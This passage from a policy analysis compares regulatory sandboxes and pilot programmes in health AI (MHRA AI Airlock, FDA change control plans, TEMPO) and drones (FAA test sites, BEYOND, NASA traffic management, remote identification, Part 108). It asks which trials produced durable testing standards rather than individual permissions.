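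- Newton's Tree monitors AI products in hospitals, so its case was about noticing when performance deteriorates after release.

Anyone writing an evaluation protocol for software like Automedica's has to decide whether a missing warning counts as an error, who marks the answers, and how many answers to check. If two doctors check 300 answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% range). That may be too high if the errors concern drug doses.

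The MHRA discussed such problems with clinicians, companies and academics at workshops on errors in generated text in February 2025 and on explanations that March. It described the results in *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* and *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, and labelled both as workshop findings rather than formal policy.

Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven technologies for uses such as clinical note-taking, cancer diagnosis and detecting eye disease, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) lists Tortus, Numan, Panakeia and Octopath among the participants. The participants looked at how to keep a device within its intended purpose, approve later updates and monitor the device in use.

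One finding was that generative AI devices without guardrails start to do things their makers did not design them for, which matters legally as well as medically. A tool that only writes up a consultation may face light regulation or none, but if it starts suggesting diagnoses, it may need much stronger evidence. Another Phase 2 finding was that devices need adequate human oversight, and that limits on updates should reflect clinical importance. For example, a two-point fall in accuracy might hardly matter in a tool that formats notes but could mean missed cancers in a diagnostic one.

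The MHRA helped to form the hypotheses and advised on suitable tests, but the participating companies carried out every test and analysed the results, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The testing was therefore joint mainly in its design, and the results are weak evidence that any particular product is safe. They are better evidence of where rules are unclear, because a company that has tried to follow a rule can explain where it got stuck, but companies also have an interest in recommending rules that they can easily meet.

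The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) and the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* both recommend changes to regulation and to the support that companies get, but the MHRA states on its pages for them that neither is formal guidance. The MHRA passed the pilot's findings to a National Commission, launched in September 2025, which advises it on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The framework was due in 2026, but in October British and American officials at a conference in Boston were still discussing how to develop better rules for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

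There is no clear public example yet of an Airlock test method entering guidance or law. Britain's stricter rules on monitoring medical devices after sale, which took effect in June 2025, probably did not result from the work with Newton's Tree. Ministers made those regulations in December 2024, while the pilot was still running and ten months before the MHRA published its findings.

### Qualified tools

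Under the FDA's Medical Device Development Tools programme, a developer submits a measurement tool, such as a questionnaire, laboratory test or computer model, with evidence that it works for a stated purpose. If the FDA qualifies the tool, any manufacturer can use it for that purpose in an application without proving again that it works. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence.

The first tool the FDA qualified under its Medical Device Development Tools programme, in 2017, was the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire. The questionnaire asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily lives and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In 2024 the FDA qualified a feature of the Apple Watch that estimates how much of the time a wearer's heart is in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Researchers can use the estimate in studies of devices that treat the condition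 by destroying small areas of heart tissue.

A qualified tool meets more of the conditions for a usable protocol than anything Pre-Cert produced. It has a stated purpose, companies that did not help develop it can use it, and its results can support a regulatory decision. Its main limitation is that the purpose is narrow. The Apple feature's qualification covers a measurement in one type of clinical study, and does not mean the FDA has accepted the watch as a general test of heart treatments. Qualification also doesn't set the score a manufacturer's own device must achieve, and a tool's developer can charge others to use it.

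No tool of this kind settles how to test generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### Change control plans

A predetermined change control plan addresses the problem that led to Pre-Cert. The maker of a device describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can release updates the plan covers without filing a new application.

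An FDA discussion paper proposed these plans for AI devices in April 2019, drawing partly on Pre-Cert's idea of overseeing software throughout its life. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, three months after the FDA had ended Pre-Cert and asked for new powers. Pre-Cert therefore probably contributed to a lasting rule, although Congress didn't give the FDA power to certify companies. The FDA issued final guidance on the plans for AI devices in December 2024. Under that guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

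A hypothetical company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on new X-rays. Before each release, the company must test the new version on 2,000 X-rays never used in training, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 87% for sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs the software flags) and 85% for specificity (the share of other X-rays it leaves unflagged).

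The spring version flags 368 of the 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 89.3%. It leaves 1,424 of the other 1,600 X-rays unflagged, or 89%, with an interval starting at 87.5%. Both results pass, so the company records the test and releases the update.

The autumn version flags only 356 collapsed lungs, or 89%. It fails because the range now starts at 85.9%, which is below the limit, even though 89% is above it. If the test had contained 1,600 collapsed lungs, the same 89% would have passed, because the range would have started at about 87.5%. The plan therefore has to set the size of the test before anyone sees a result.

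The protocol should also limit the number of attempts. If a version that is too weak to release has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests ten such versions independently has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

Later the company decides to offer the software for children. Children's X-rays look different from adults', and the plan covers only adults, so the company needs to submit a new application however well the software performs.

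The FDA's general requirements for these plans are a durable standard, since any manufacturer can use them. But the X-rays and limits used for the test in this example belong to one company, and a competitor could write a plan with an easier test if the FDA accepted it. Two approved products might then each have passed their own test without anyone knowing which is better. A qualified tool could solve this if several companies used it in their plans, but the FDA does not require them to.

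### TEMPO: enforcement discretion in exchange for data

In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot that openly relies on the agency choosing not to enforce some requirements. TEMPO is linked to ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. ACCESS pays organisations for managing chronic diseases and ties the payments to measurable improvements in patients' health.

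A company in TEMPO asks the FDA not to enforce certain rules while ACCESS patients use its device. The FDA's notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), gives as examples the requirement for authorisation before sale, the rules for investigational devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethical review of research. In return, the company collects data on how patients fare, shares them with the FDA and uses them to apply for normal authorisation. The FDA asks for performance goals, a statistical plan, a timeline and interim reports, possibly every six months. It doesn't promise to authorise the device.

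The FDA's pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients and requires a clinician to supervise the treatment. A company still needs authorisation to sell its device for the same purpose outside ACCESS, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

The FDA's legal authority is again in doubt. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) argues that it is unclear whether the agency may let devices in the pilot onto the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot. The post also raises the question of whether companies in the pilot must register their devices and follow quality-system rules. The FDA has since said it generally expects both, although companies can ask for relief from some of the quality rules.

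The FDA (2026) named the first participant, the diabetes technology company Dexcom, on 22 July. Three more had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Cadence makes software that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and SonderMind has an app for adults with depression or anxiety. Limbic offers therapy for the same conditions through phone calls with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. The FDA appears to have selected no other companies by early December 2026, although it plans to take up to about ten in each of four clinical areas.

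The FDA requires participants to be based in the United States, but MedTech Dive describes one of them, Limbic, as a London company. To meet the FDA's definition, a company needs a US legal entity, a federal tax number and certain records stored in the country, so a foreign firm can presumably qualify through a subsidiary.

There are no published patient results yet. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Patients are therefore using the devices before the FDA knows whether they work, and this early use is the companies' benefit from the exchange.

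How much the FDA learns will depend on each company's comparison. Suppose a clinic enrols people whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) averages 158, and three months later the average is 146. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people often enrol when their readings are unusually high. If the average for similar patients without the software fell to 150, the software can account for only 4 of the 12 points. In its notice, the FDA asks for performance goals but not for a comparison group, so a company could meet a goal of "below 150" even if its software helped no one.

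TEMPO is more likely than Pre-Cert was to produce comparable measurements. Medicare will measure patients' outcomes across ACCESS and publish risk-adjusted results, and the FDA considers whether a company's plan fits those outcomes. Ten companies that all report changes in blood pressure are easier to compare than nine companies with 250 measures of their own. However, the published results will cover whole organisations, including their doctors and nurses as well as their software.

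TEMPO could also produce a lasting standard through the De Novo pathway. If one of these devices is the first of its type to be authorised, the FDA will set special controls for it, and later equivalents from other companies will have to meet them too. This made De Novo awkward for Pre-Cert, but it would be an advantage here because the FDA would turn what it learned from one company's patients into a requirement for every company making that type of device.

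### Singapore's telemedicine licence

Singapore went from a telemedicine sandbox to a general licensing requirement in about five years. Its old law licensed clinics by their premises, a poor fit for doctors who saw patients by video. In April 2018 the Ministry of Health opened a sandbox in which companies including Doctor Anywhere and WhiteCoat worked under agreed safeguards while officials studied the risks. The sandbox closed in early 2021. Since June 2023, a provider of remote consultations with doctors has needed an outpatient medical licence that covers remote care, whether or not it took part in the sandbox.

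The ministry began consulting on a law that would license services instead of premises in January 2018, three months before the sandbox opened, so the sandbox was probably not the reason for the new licensing system. Lessons from the trial more plausibly shaped the conditions for remote care.

The licence is a durable standard, but it sets duties for providers rather than testing how well they treat patients. In December 2024 the ministry revoked the licence of MaNaDr Clinic, a telemedicine provider, after finding that more than 100,000 of its consultations in a single month lasted one minute or less.

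## Drones: what flight trials produced

Since August 2016, US rules known as Part 107 have let certified pilots fly drones under 55 pounds in many places without asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first. Pilots must generally stay below 400 feet and keep the drone in sight, partly because a pilot who can't see it may not notice a helicopter approaching it.

This rule means that operators who want to inspect 200 miles of pipeline or carry blood samples across a city need forbearance from the regulator. They must get a waiver or an exemption and show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

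The FAA has used trials to enable such flights and to learn what rules should replace individual permissions. NASA ran separate trials of software for managing drone traffic, and industry committees wrote technical standards.

### The test sites

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to set up six drone test sites, which were operating by 2014. A seventh, in New Mexico, joined in 2016. The sites belong to public bodies such as universities and state agencies. Companies pay to test there, often because the site already has FAA approval for the kind of flight they want. The FAA did not fund the sites' general operations, and its officials told GAO that they could not direct the research unless the agency paid for it.

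The sites logged 14,917 flights between April 2015 and December 2018, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020). Virginia's site logged the most (4,379) and New Mexico's the fewest (267). The annual total fell from 6,008 in 2016 to 2,788 in 2018, partly because Part 107 let companies do simpler tests without special approval.

Some companies used the sites to gather evidence to support their requests for flight permission. One insurer worked with the Virginia site for more than a year to show that it could safely inspect property with drones flying over people and beyond the pilot's sight. They ran dozens of experiments, including some on what happens if a drone suddenly loses power. In November 2018 the FAA approved these flights in sparsely populated communities nationwide. Many other operators had the same questions about falling drones, but the approval covered only the insurer.

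The sites told the FAA how long each flight under their special approvals lasted, whether it went beyond the operator's sight and whether there was an accident. The FAA had planned to analyse these records by September 2016 and share the trends. More than three years later, GAO found that the agency had used test-site data directly in only a few cases. In one, the FAA developed a noise certification standard using data from a university research project at a site, not the flight records.

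GAO described how analysts could combine records of accidents and lost radio links with data on drone type and time of day to see which conditions were riskier. The results would have needed careful interpretation because companies chose what to fly and when. A drone model with many crashes might have been the one they tested hardest.

FAA staff did learn from the test sites. They told GAO that the sites had operated safely under flexible approvals, which made the FAA confident enough to offer similar flexibility to other operators.

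GAO recommended that the FAA write a plan for analysing the data. The FAA issued one in September 2020, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The plan lists questions for analysts to answer, so it shows what the FAA intended to learn but not whether the answers changed a rule.

### The Integration Pilot Program

In October 2017 a presidential memorandum created the Integration Pilot Program, which paired state, local and tribal governments with drone companies. The government chose ten lead participants in May 2018, but a mosquito control district in Florida withdrew for lack of funds. The other nine included the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, the cities of Reno and San Diego, and the transport departments of Kansas, North Carolina and North Dakota.

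Participants in FAA's drone Integration Pilot Program had made more than 21,000 flights by 25 October 2020, according to the agency's *IPP Final Report* (2021). At a hospital campus in Raleigh, UPS and the drone maker Matternet flew medical specimens 1,663 times and cut the average delivery time from an hour to three minutes. Police in Chula Vista, near San Diego, flew drones to emergencies 3,900 times. In Alaska, a university team inspected a five-mile stretch of the trans-Alaska pipeline, using ground radar and equipment on the drone to watch for other aircraft.

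The total of 21,000 flights overstates how much difficult flying took place. Most flights were for package delivery, and the FAA counted training flights and empty return trips among them. In 2019, 62% of flights needed no waiver, and 29% included advanced operations such as flying over people or beyond the pilot's sight.

None of the 21,000 flights injured anyone or damaged property, but the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000 (3 ÷ 21,000, the approximation used earlier for clinical answers). That figure applies only to this mixture of flights, and is of little use for estimating the risk of routine deliveries over a city with nobody watching the sky.

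The main technical result was that no participant found a comprehensive way to fly drones beyond the operator's sight without human observers, because the available radar and collision avoidance systems were too expensive to use widely. Collision avoidance tests also had no pass mark because, as the FAA noted, drones must stay "well clear" of crewed aircraft but nobody had quantified the distance in the rule.

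An industry standard for collision avoidance, published in 2020 by ASTM International, treats a small drone as well clear if it is at least 2,000 feet away horizontally or 250 feet vertically. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had derived those figures from simulated encounters between aircraft, not from the pilot program's flights.

The pilot contributed more directly to how the FAA certifies small drones. The agency used data from the pilot to help develop a durability and reliability test, in which a maker shows mainly through successful flights that a drone is airworthy. After such testing, the FAA certified Matternet's M2, the model that had carried specimens in Raleigh, in September 2022. However, the agency set airworthiness criteria separately for each model, so another maker could follow the same approach but not reuse Matternet's approval.

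The programme also led to the first two air carrier certificates for drone delivery companies, which went to Wing and UPS Flight Forward. The air carrier rules were written for aircraft with pilots on board, so both companies also needed exemptions. The FAA concluded that issuing waivers and exemptions case by case was cumbersome and limited the number of flights, and recommended moving to certifications and revised regulations.

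The transport department's inspector general reviewed the programme in April 2022. HSToday reported that the review found the programme's results had not fully met participants' expectations, and that problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation had hindered it. Staff turnover and poor coordination between FAA offices frustrated participants. The auditors also warned that the FAA had carried some of these problems over into the next programme.

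### BEYOND and the growth of permissions

The FAA launched the next programme, BEYOND, in October 2020, aiming to have drones fly under established rules instead of waivers. In its first phase, participants made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them (69%) beyond the pilot's sight. These figures come from a 2025 audit by the inspector general, described in Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

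But fewer than 763 of the flights beyond sight, or 1.6%, flew without a visual observer, a person who watches the drone or the surrounding airspace. A company inspecting a long power line can't afford to station people all the way along it. BEYOND therefore produced little evidence about the flights that would benefit most from a general rule.

Even the figure of 763 is uncertain. FAA records showed that one operator had used observers, but the operator told the auditors that it had not. The auditors also found mistakes in how the FAA assigned operators to programmes, and conflicting flight counts for another operator. Most lead participants missed most of the programme's six performance measures.

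In its audit, the inspector general found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data from its partnership programmes to inform rulemaking. The team writing the rules had also decided it no longer needed the data on social and economic benefits that BEYOND was supposed to collect.

The FAA announced in August 2026 that it would select eight more governments for a second phase, which would include work on flights at airports and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Daleo says the first phase ended in 2025, but Unmanned Airspace says it ended in 2024.

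FAA approvals for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The FAA granted these through waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates, although Commercial UAV News' *Regulation Update* describes the increase as a rise in waivers. The FAA had issued only 190 waivers for such flights by October 2024, according to DRONELIFE (2025). The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how many permissions resulted from the trials.

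Operators still need individual permission. *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA authorised the drone company Skyways to fly beyond the pilot's sight from a Shell facility in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf.

The FAA has turned another common waiver into a general rule. In January 2021 it amended Part 107 to allow night flights without a waiver. The pilot needs suitable training, and the drone needs an anti-collision light visible for at least three statute miles, according to GAO. The original 2016 rule already required a three-mile light at twilight, and the FAA used the same distance in its night waivers. The waivers gave the FAA experience of night flights, but they were not the source of the three-mile requirement.

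### NASA's traffic management trials

If two companies fly drones beyond sight over the same town, neither pilot can see the other's aircraft, and air traffic controllers don't normally direct drones at that height. NASA proposed that operators coordinate through software, with private companies acting as service suppliers. It tested the idea with the FAA and industry at four levels of difficulty:

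- **Level 1 (2015)** covered rural flights for purposes such as farming and firefighting. Operators reserved airspace through the software and used digital boundaries to stay inside it.
- **Level 2 (2016)** extended the system to flights beyond sight over sparsely populated land, including tests in Nevada.
- **Level 3 (2018)** covered moderately populated areas. Teams tested communications, tracking and ways to keep drones apart, including from aircraft that did not share their plans.
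- **Level 4 (2019)** moved into the cities of Reno and Corpus Christi, where tall buildings can block radio and satellite signals.

The FAA's test sites in Nevada and Texas ran the Level 4 flights. In these trials, the sites were more useful for standards than one would expect from their flight logs, because NASA brought a common set of questions and software for several companies to test.

The FAA then ran its own traffic management pilot. The inspector general found in *FAA Has Made Progress on a UAS Traffic Management Framework, but Key Challenges Remain* (2022) that participants considered the pilot successful, but that the agency had not finalised how to use the results in its near-term work.

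By then, an ASTM committee had written F3548, a standard for traffic management software. Under the standard, an operator's service supplier describes a planned flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. Before accepting the plan, the supplier uses a shared discovery service to find other suppliers with flights nearby, then asks them for details of those flights.

Suppose one drone has a block of airspace from 200 to 300 feet between 10:00 and 10:06. A second operator plans to fly over the same streets from 250 to 350 feet between 10:04 and 10:10. The blocks overlap between 250 and 300 feet for two minutes. If the flights have equal priority and the regulator does not allow such overlaps, the second operator's supplier has to reject the plan. The operator can then leave after 10:06 or stay above 300 feet. If a drone strays outside its block, its supplier has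 to alert the others concerned.

F3548 can't prevent a collision with a helicopter whose pilot has shared no plan, so drones still need another way to avoid such aircraft.

Software companies can test much of this automatically. An open-source project called InterUSS provides programs that send conflicting plans to two suppliers' systems and check whether the second system rejects its plan. A supplier that took no part in NASA's trials can run the same programs to find where its software fails. F3548 therefore comes with something close to a usable protocol, although a pass shows only that the systems exchange and handle plans correctly, not that the drones will follow those plans in a strong wind.

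The FAA has used this kind of software in real operations. It set up a process for approving traffic management suppliers and issued the first acceptance letter in May 2024. That July, after using the process, it let several companies fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace in North Texas, Unmanned Airspace reported. The delivery companies Wing and Zipline received the first authorisations.

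There is good evidence that NASA's trials influenced the F3548 standard. NASA tested a network of private suppliers that exchanged plans as timed blocks of airspace and monitored whether drones stayed inside them, and the standard uses the same design. Companies from the trials also worked on the standard. But industry developed much of the discovery service through InterUSS, so NASA deserves only part of the credit.

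### Remote identification

Remote identification works like a car's number plate, except that it also reveals where the drone and its pilot are. The drone broadcasts this information by radio, usually over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and people nearby can pick it up on a phone.

The Integration Pilot Program included small tests of the idea. Wing ran one in Virginia with 15 people and received positive feedback from police and emergency workers. In San Diego, Uber and the Chula Vista police demonstrated the technology to federal agencies. According to the FAA, Wing planned to apply the lessons to its later work on identification.

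In July 2016, before the pilot began, Congress told the FAA to bring industry together to develop consensus standards for identifying drones remotely. ASTM produced the first version of its standard, F3411, around the time the FAA proposed a rule in December 2019. The standard and the proposed rule both covered direct radio broadcasts and messages sent over the internet.

The FAA received more than 50,000 comments on its proposal, many of which objected to the internet requirement. In January 2021 it published a final rule that required only the broadcast. ASTM then revised F3411 and wrote a companion document, F3586, that adapts it to the American rule. Public consultation and the FAA's decision influenced the finished method at least as much as the small trials did.

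### How a means of compliance works

The FAA used F3586 and F3411 as a means of compliance, a technical method that a regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a general rule. The FAA sets the required result in a regulation, and an industry committee works out how to achieve and test it. If the FAA accepts the method, any manufacturer can use it. A manufacturer can also propose a different method and try to show that it works equally well.

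The regulation sets these limits for a drone with built-in remote identification:

| What the FAA limits | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position of the drone and control station | Within 100 feet of the true position, with 95% probability |
| Altitude of the drone | Within 150 feet of the true altitude, with 95% probability |
| Altitude of the control station | Within 15 feet of the true altitude, with 95% probability |
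| Delay between measuring and broadcasting a position | At most 1 second |
| Frequency of broadcasts | At least once per second |

F3411 defines the message format so that receivers can read signals from different makers' drones. F3586 describes how a manufacturer shows that its product meets the FAA's requirements. The FAA accepted F3586 in August 2022, with F3411 as the underlying technical standard. A manufacturer tests its design and sends the FAA a declaration of compliance. It must also arrange regular independent audits and let the FAA inspect its facilities and technical data.

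The manufacturer does most of the testing. Suppose it compares 400 broadcast positions with a precise reference and finds that 388, or 97%, are within 100 feet, which looks like a comfortable pass. If all 400 came from one flight under a clear sky, the FAA can learn little from them about accuracy between tall buildings. Errors in satellite positions also tend to persist from one second to the next, so 400 consecutive readings contain much less information than 400 independent ones. A good test method should specify where and when to fly as well as how many readings to take.

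The FAA gave operators extra time to adopt the new standard. Most had to comply from September 2023, but suitable equipment was hard to find, so the agency said it would generally not enforce the rule against them until March 2024. The delay applied across the industry, and the requirement remained in force after it ended.

Remote identification is a durable standard. Makers that never joined a trial use it, and the FAA can reject their declarations. Its limits are also modest enough to measure with ordinary equipment. A comparable test for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft is harder to write because it has to cover different speeds, approach angles, backgrounds and weather.

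### Europe's risk assessment method

European regulators standardised how drone operators apply for permission before they had standards for all the technology. Many operators who want to fly drones beyond their line of sight in the EU need an authorisation, and they commonly apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

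In SORA, the operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and the area below, and then assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two results give a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and their procedures.

For example, under version 2.0, a drone two metres across that flies beyond the pilot's sight over a sparsely populated area starts with a ground risk of 4. If the chance of meeting another aircraft is low, the operation is at level III. Adding a parachute with adequate test evidence can reduce the ground risk to 3 and the operation to level II, provided that the operator also has a suitable emergency plan.

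JARUS developed SORA mainly through expert judgement and risk modelling, without a shared flight programme like BEYOND. Britain has used its own version since April 2025. SORA is a durable standard for assessing risk, which suggests that regulators can write a general method without running joint trials first. But each operator still has to apply for its own authorisation, and officials have to judge the evidence. If two makers test their parachutes differently, SORA alone can't show which parachute is better.

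### Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general US rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Operators could get a permit or certificate under common requirements instead of seeking a waiver. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met FAA-accepted standards, much as they do for remote identification. The FAA would also certify traffic management suppliers, and it told the inspector general it expected to use industry consensus standards to do so.

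By 3 December 2026 the rule was still not final. The White House office that reviews regulations had held it since 10 July, and the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

One difficult question is who gives way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to give way to drones, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 for more comments on this issue. In February, GAO recommended that the agency set clear roles and technical milestones for how drones will communicate with other aircraft and avoid them.

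In its proposal, the FAA draws on its experience with waivers, exemptions and partnership programmes. That experience shows that companies can carry out many kinds of flight safely under conditions, which helps to justify a general rule, but it is weaker evidence for any particular technical limit. A few weeks before the FAA published the proposal, the inspector general reported that the agency was not using comprehensive programme data in rulemaking. The flights probably influenced the proposal mostly through what staff and companies had learned from them.

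Traffic management is an exception, because the approvals in North Texas can be traced back through F3548 to NASA's trials. Even here, the FAA can set a general requirement in the regulation and accept F3548 separately rather than writing F3548 into it, which makes later updates easier.

Much of the technical work will remain after Part 108 is published. Industry officials see the rule as a starting point for commercial growth, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*. Companies will need accepted means of compliance before they can rely on the rule for a new drone, and some may need individual permissions until then.

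### Would the standards have appeared without the trials?

The remote identification standard would probably have emerged without the American trials. Congress called for one in 2016, and in 2017 DJI, the largest drone maker, launched a system that let police identify its drones by radio. The EU adopted its own requirement for many drones in 2019. Police and airports wanted to know who was flying nearby, and the basic technology already existed. The trials may still have improved details or reassured officials.

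The case for NASA's trials is stronger. Competing companies had to connect their software and handle the same flights, which exposed problems that a committee could easily have missed when reviewing documents. Without NASA, some standard would probably still have appeared, because delivery companies need to share airspace and Europe was developing its own traffic management system. But it might have arrived later or used a different design.

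The FAA also had experience working with ASTM. It had relied on industry standards for light-sport aircraft since 2004 and extended the approach to other small aeroplanes in 2017. Drone companies therefore knew how a technical method could become an accepted means of compliance, whether or not the method came from a trial.

The case for crediting any of these standards to the Integration Pilot Program and BEYOND is weaker, even though the two programs recorded more than 91,000 flights. Their participants mostly set out to show that they could safely deliver a parcel or inspect a power line in one place. NASA's teams were trying to find out what information two competing companies must exchange to keep their drones apart, which a committee could write into a standard.

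## Why some trials leave standards and others leave permissions

NASA's drone trials led to a method that any software supplier can use, while the FAA's much larger flight programmes mostly led to permissions. The number of flights clearly doesn't explain the difference. Five other causes might:

- The partners agreed on a quantity to measure, so results from different firms meant the same thing.
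- Participants had a duty to share data with the public body or with each other.
- Somebody maintained the method after the trial.
- A rule gave the method legal effect.
- The product changed slowly enough for the method to stay relevant.

The table applies these to ten trials in finance, health and aviation. The entries are judgements, and a few could reasonably go the other way.

| Trial | What it left | Agreed quantity | Duty to share data | Maintainer | Legal effect | Slow change |
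|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Permissions and guidance | No | Yes | No | No | Varies |
| Upstart's no-action letter | A temporary permission | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Veritas | A public toolkit, use unproven | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Precertification | Lessons for the FDA | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Airlock | Reports and recommendations | No | Partly | No | No | No |
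| Singapore's telemedicine sandbox | Licence conditions for all providers | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAA test sites | Permissions | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Integration Pilot Program and BEYOND | Permissions, and data for a reliability test | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| NASA's traffic management trials | A technical standard (F3548) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Remote identification trials | A technical standard (F3411) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

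### Which causes matter

A duty to share data does not explain why some trials left standards and others left permissions. The FCA, the CFPB and the FAA all required participants to report data and still ended up mainly with permissions, while the remote identification standard emerged without such a duty. Data seem to help only when somebody has already decided what to measure. The FAA's test sites sent it flight records for years before the agency wrote a plan for analysing them.

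Whether the participants agreed on what to measure is a better guide to whether a trial will leave a standard. Both drone standards start from something any laboratory can check, such as whether two blocks of airspace overlap, and both have a committee that revises them. Veritas had people to maintain its toolkit but no agreed measure, because each bank defined fairness for itself. Singapore's telemedicine licence is the exception, since it covers every provider without an agreed measurement.

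Explaining durable standards by their legal effect is nearly circular, since a method that a regulator accepts from every firm is already a durable standard. It may matter more whether companies expect a rule while they are still working on the method. For instance, Congress's call for remote identification standards gave drone makers a reason to settle the details.

Slow change also fits the pattern, but only if it means slow change in the quantity being measured. A drone's position means the same thing for any design, even though drones changed quickly during these trials. Upstart's model changed too fast for the CFPB to review each version, but a comparison of approval rates between groups would have remained valid after every update. A fast-changing product seems to rule out a standard only when the test depends on the product's details.

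Ten cases can't prove much of this. Five yes-or-no causes can combine in 32 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of them. The two technical standards share an industry, a regulator and a standards body, so almost any feature of American aviation could explain them equally well. The causes are also hard to separate, because engineers agree on a quantity more easily when the problem is simple, and a simple problem might have produced a standard anyway.

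Two methods not in the table, the FDA's heart failure questionnaire and Europe's SORA risk assessment, make the trials look even less important. Each has a defined score, an owner and regulators who accept the results, and neither came from a sandbox or a shared flight programme. A trial is probably most useful when nobody yet knows what to measure, as when NASA made competing companies connect their software.

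### The case for sandboxes and the case against

Scholars have mostly argued about the broader question of whether sandboxes are good policy. That debate matters for standards because a trial that misleads the regulator can also produce a bad method.

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor quoted in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), makes the usual case for sandboxes. He argues that firms get to market sooner when they know how the rules apply to them, and that a regulator can adjust a sandbox much faster than a legislature can amend a law. He adds that customers have safeguards during the test, and that officials who work alongside firms can write better rules afterwards.

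The evidence for this is uneven. Studies of how the FCA's sandbox affects funding disagree, and they mainly concern benefits to firms. Evidence that regulators learn something comes mostly from individual cases. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot brought together 17 organisations that use AI and 16 specialist testers. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* reports that one chatbot in the pilot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. Any other tester can use that finding by testing in a second language.

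Allen, a law professor and leading critic of sandboxes, argues that after ten years there is hardly any evidence that they benefit the public. Regulators get a skewed picture because firms volunteer. They learn nothing about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about those that insist the law doesn't cover them. Once officials have chosen a firm, they also want it to succeed, so they may support it uncritically and hesitate to share what they know with other regulators.

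She also doubts that learning requires relaxed rules. She cites a 2019 report by a UN special advocate and Cambridge researchers that found regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. Cross-border trials were harder still. Of 38 applications to a network of financial regulators, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests.

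Parts of Allen's argument are weaker. She treats relaxed rules as integral to most sandboxes, but the FCA seems to have relaxed few. Her case against AI sandboxes also rests partly on doubts about whether generative AI is useful, which later models have made outdated. Better models don't resolve her worry about cheerleading, though, and they make weak protection more harmful.

Some of the best evidence on what happens after a sandbox comes from Canada. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found 19 crypto trading platforms still operating under individual waivers, long after regulators began overseeing such firms this way in a sandbox. The waivers' terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. Regulators tended to act on a new risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already hurt customers badly enough to attract attention. But they did reduce the biggest danger,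 that a platform would steal or lose its customers' assets. Sarro asks when regulators should have to replace such waivers with general rules, and in Canada nothing seems to have forced them to.

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the FCA of "riskwashing", which means making a product seem less risky through a superficial imitation of risk assessment. They model the term on greenwashing. They argue that a small test with selected customers can't reveal effects on the whole financial system, that the conversation between the regulator and the firm is hidden from everyone else, and that officials can't independently judge a product they help to shape.

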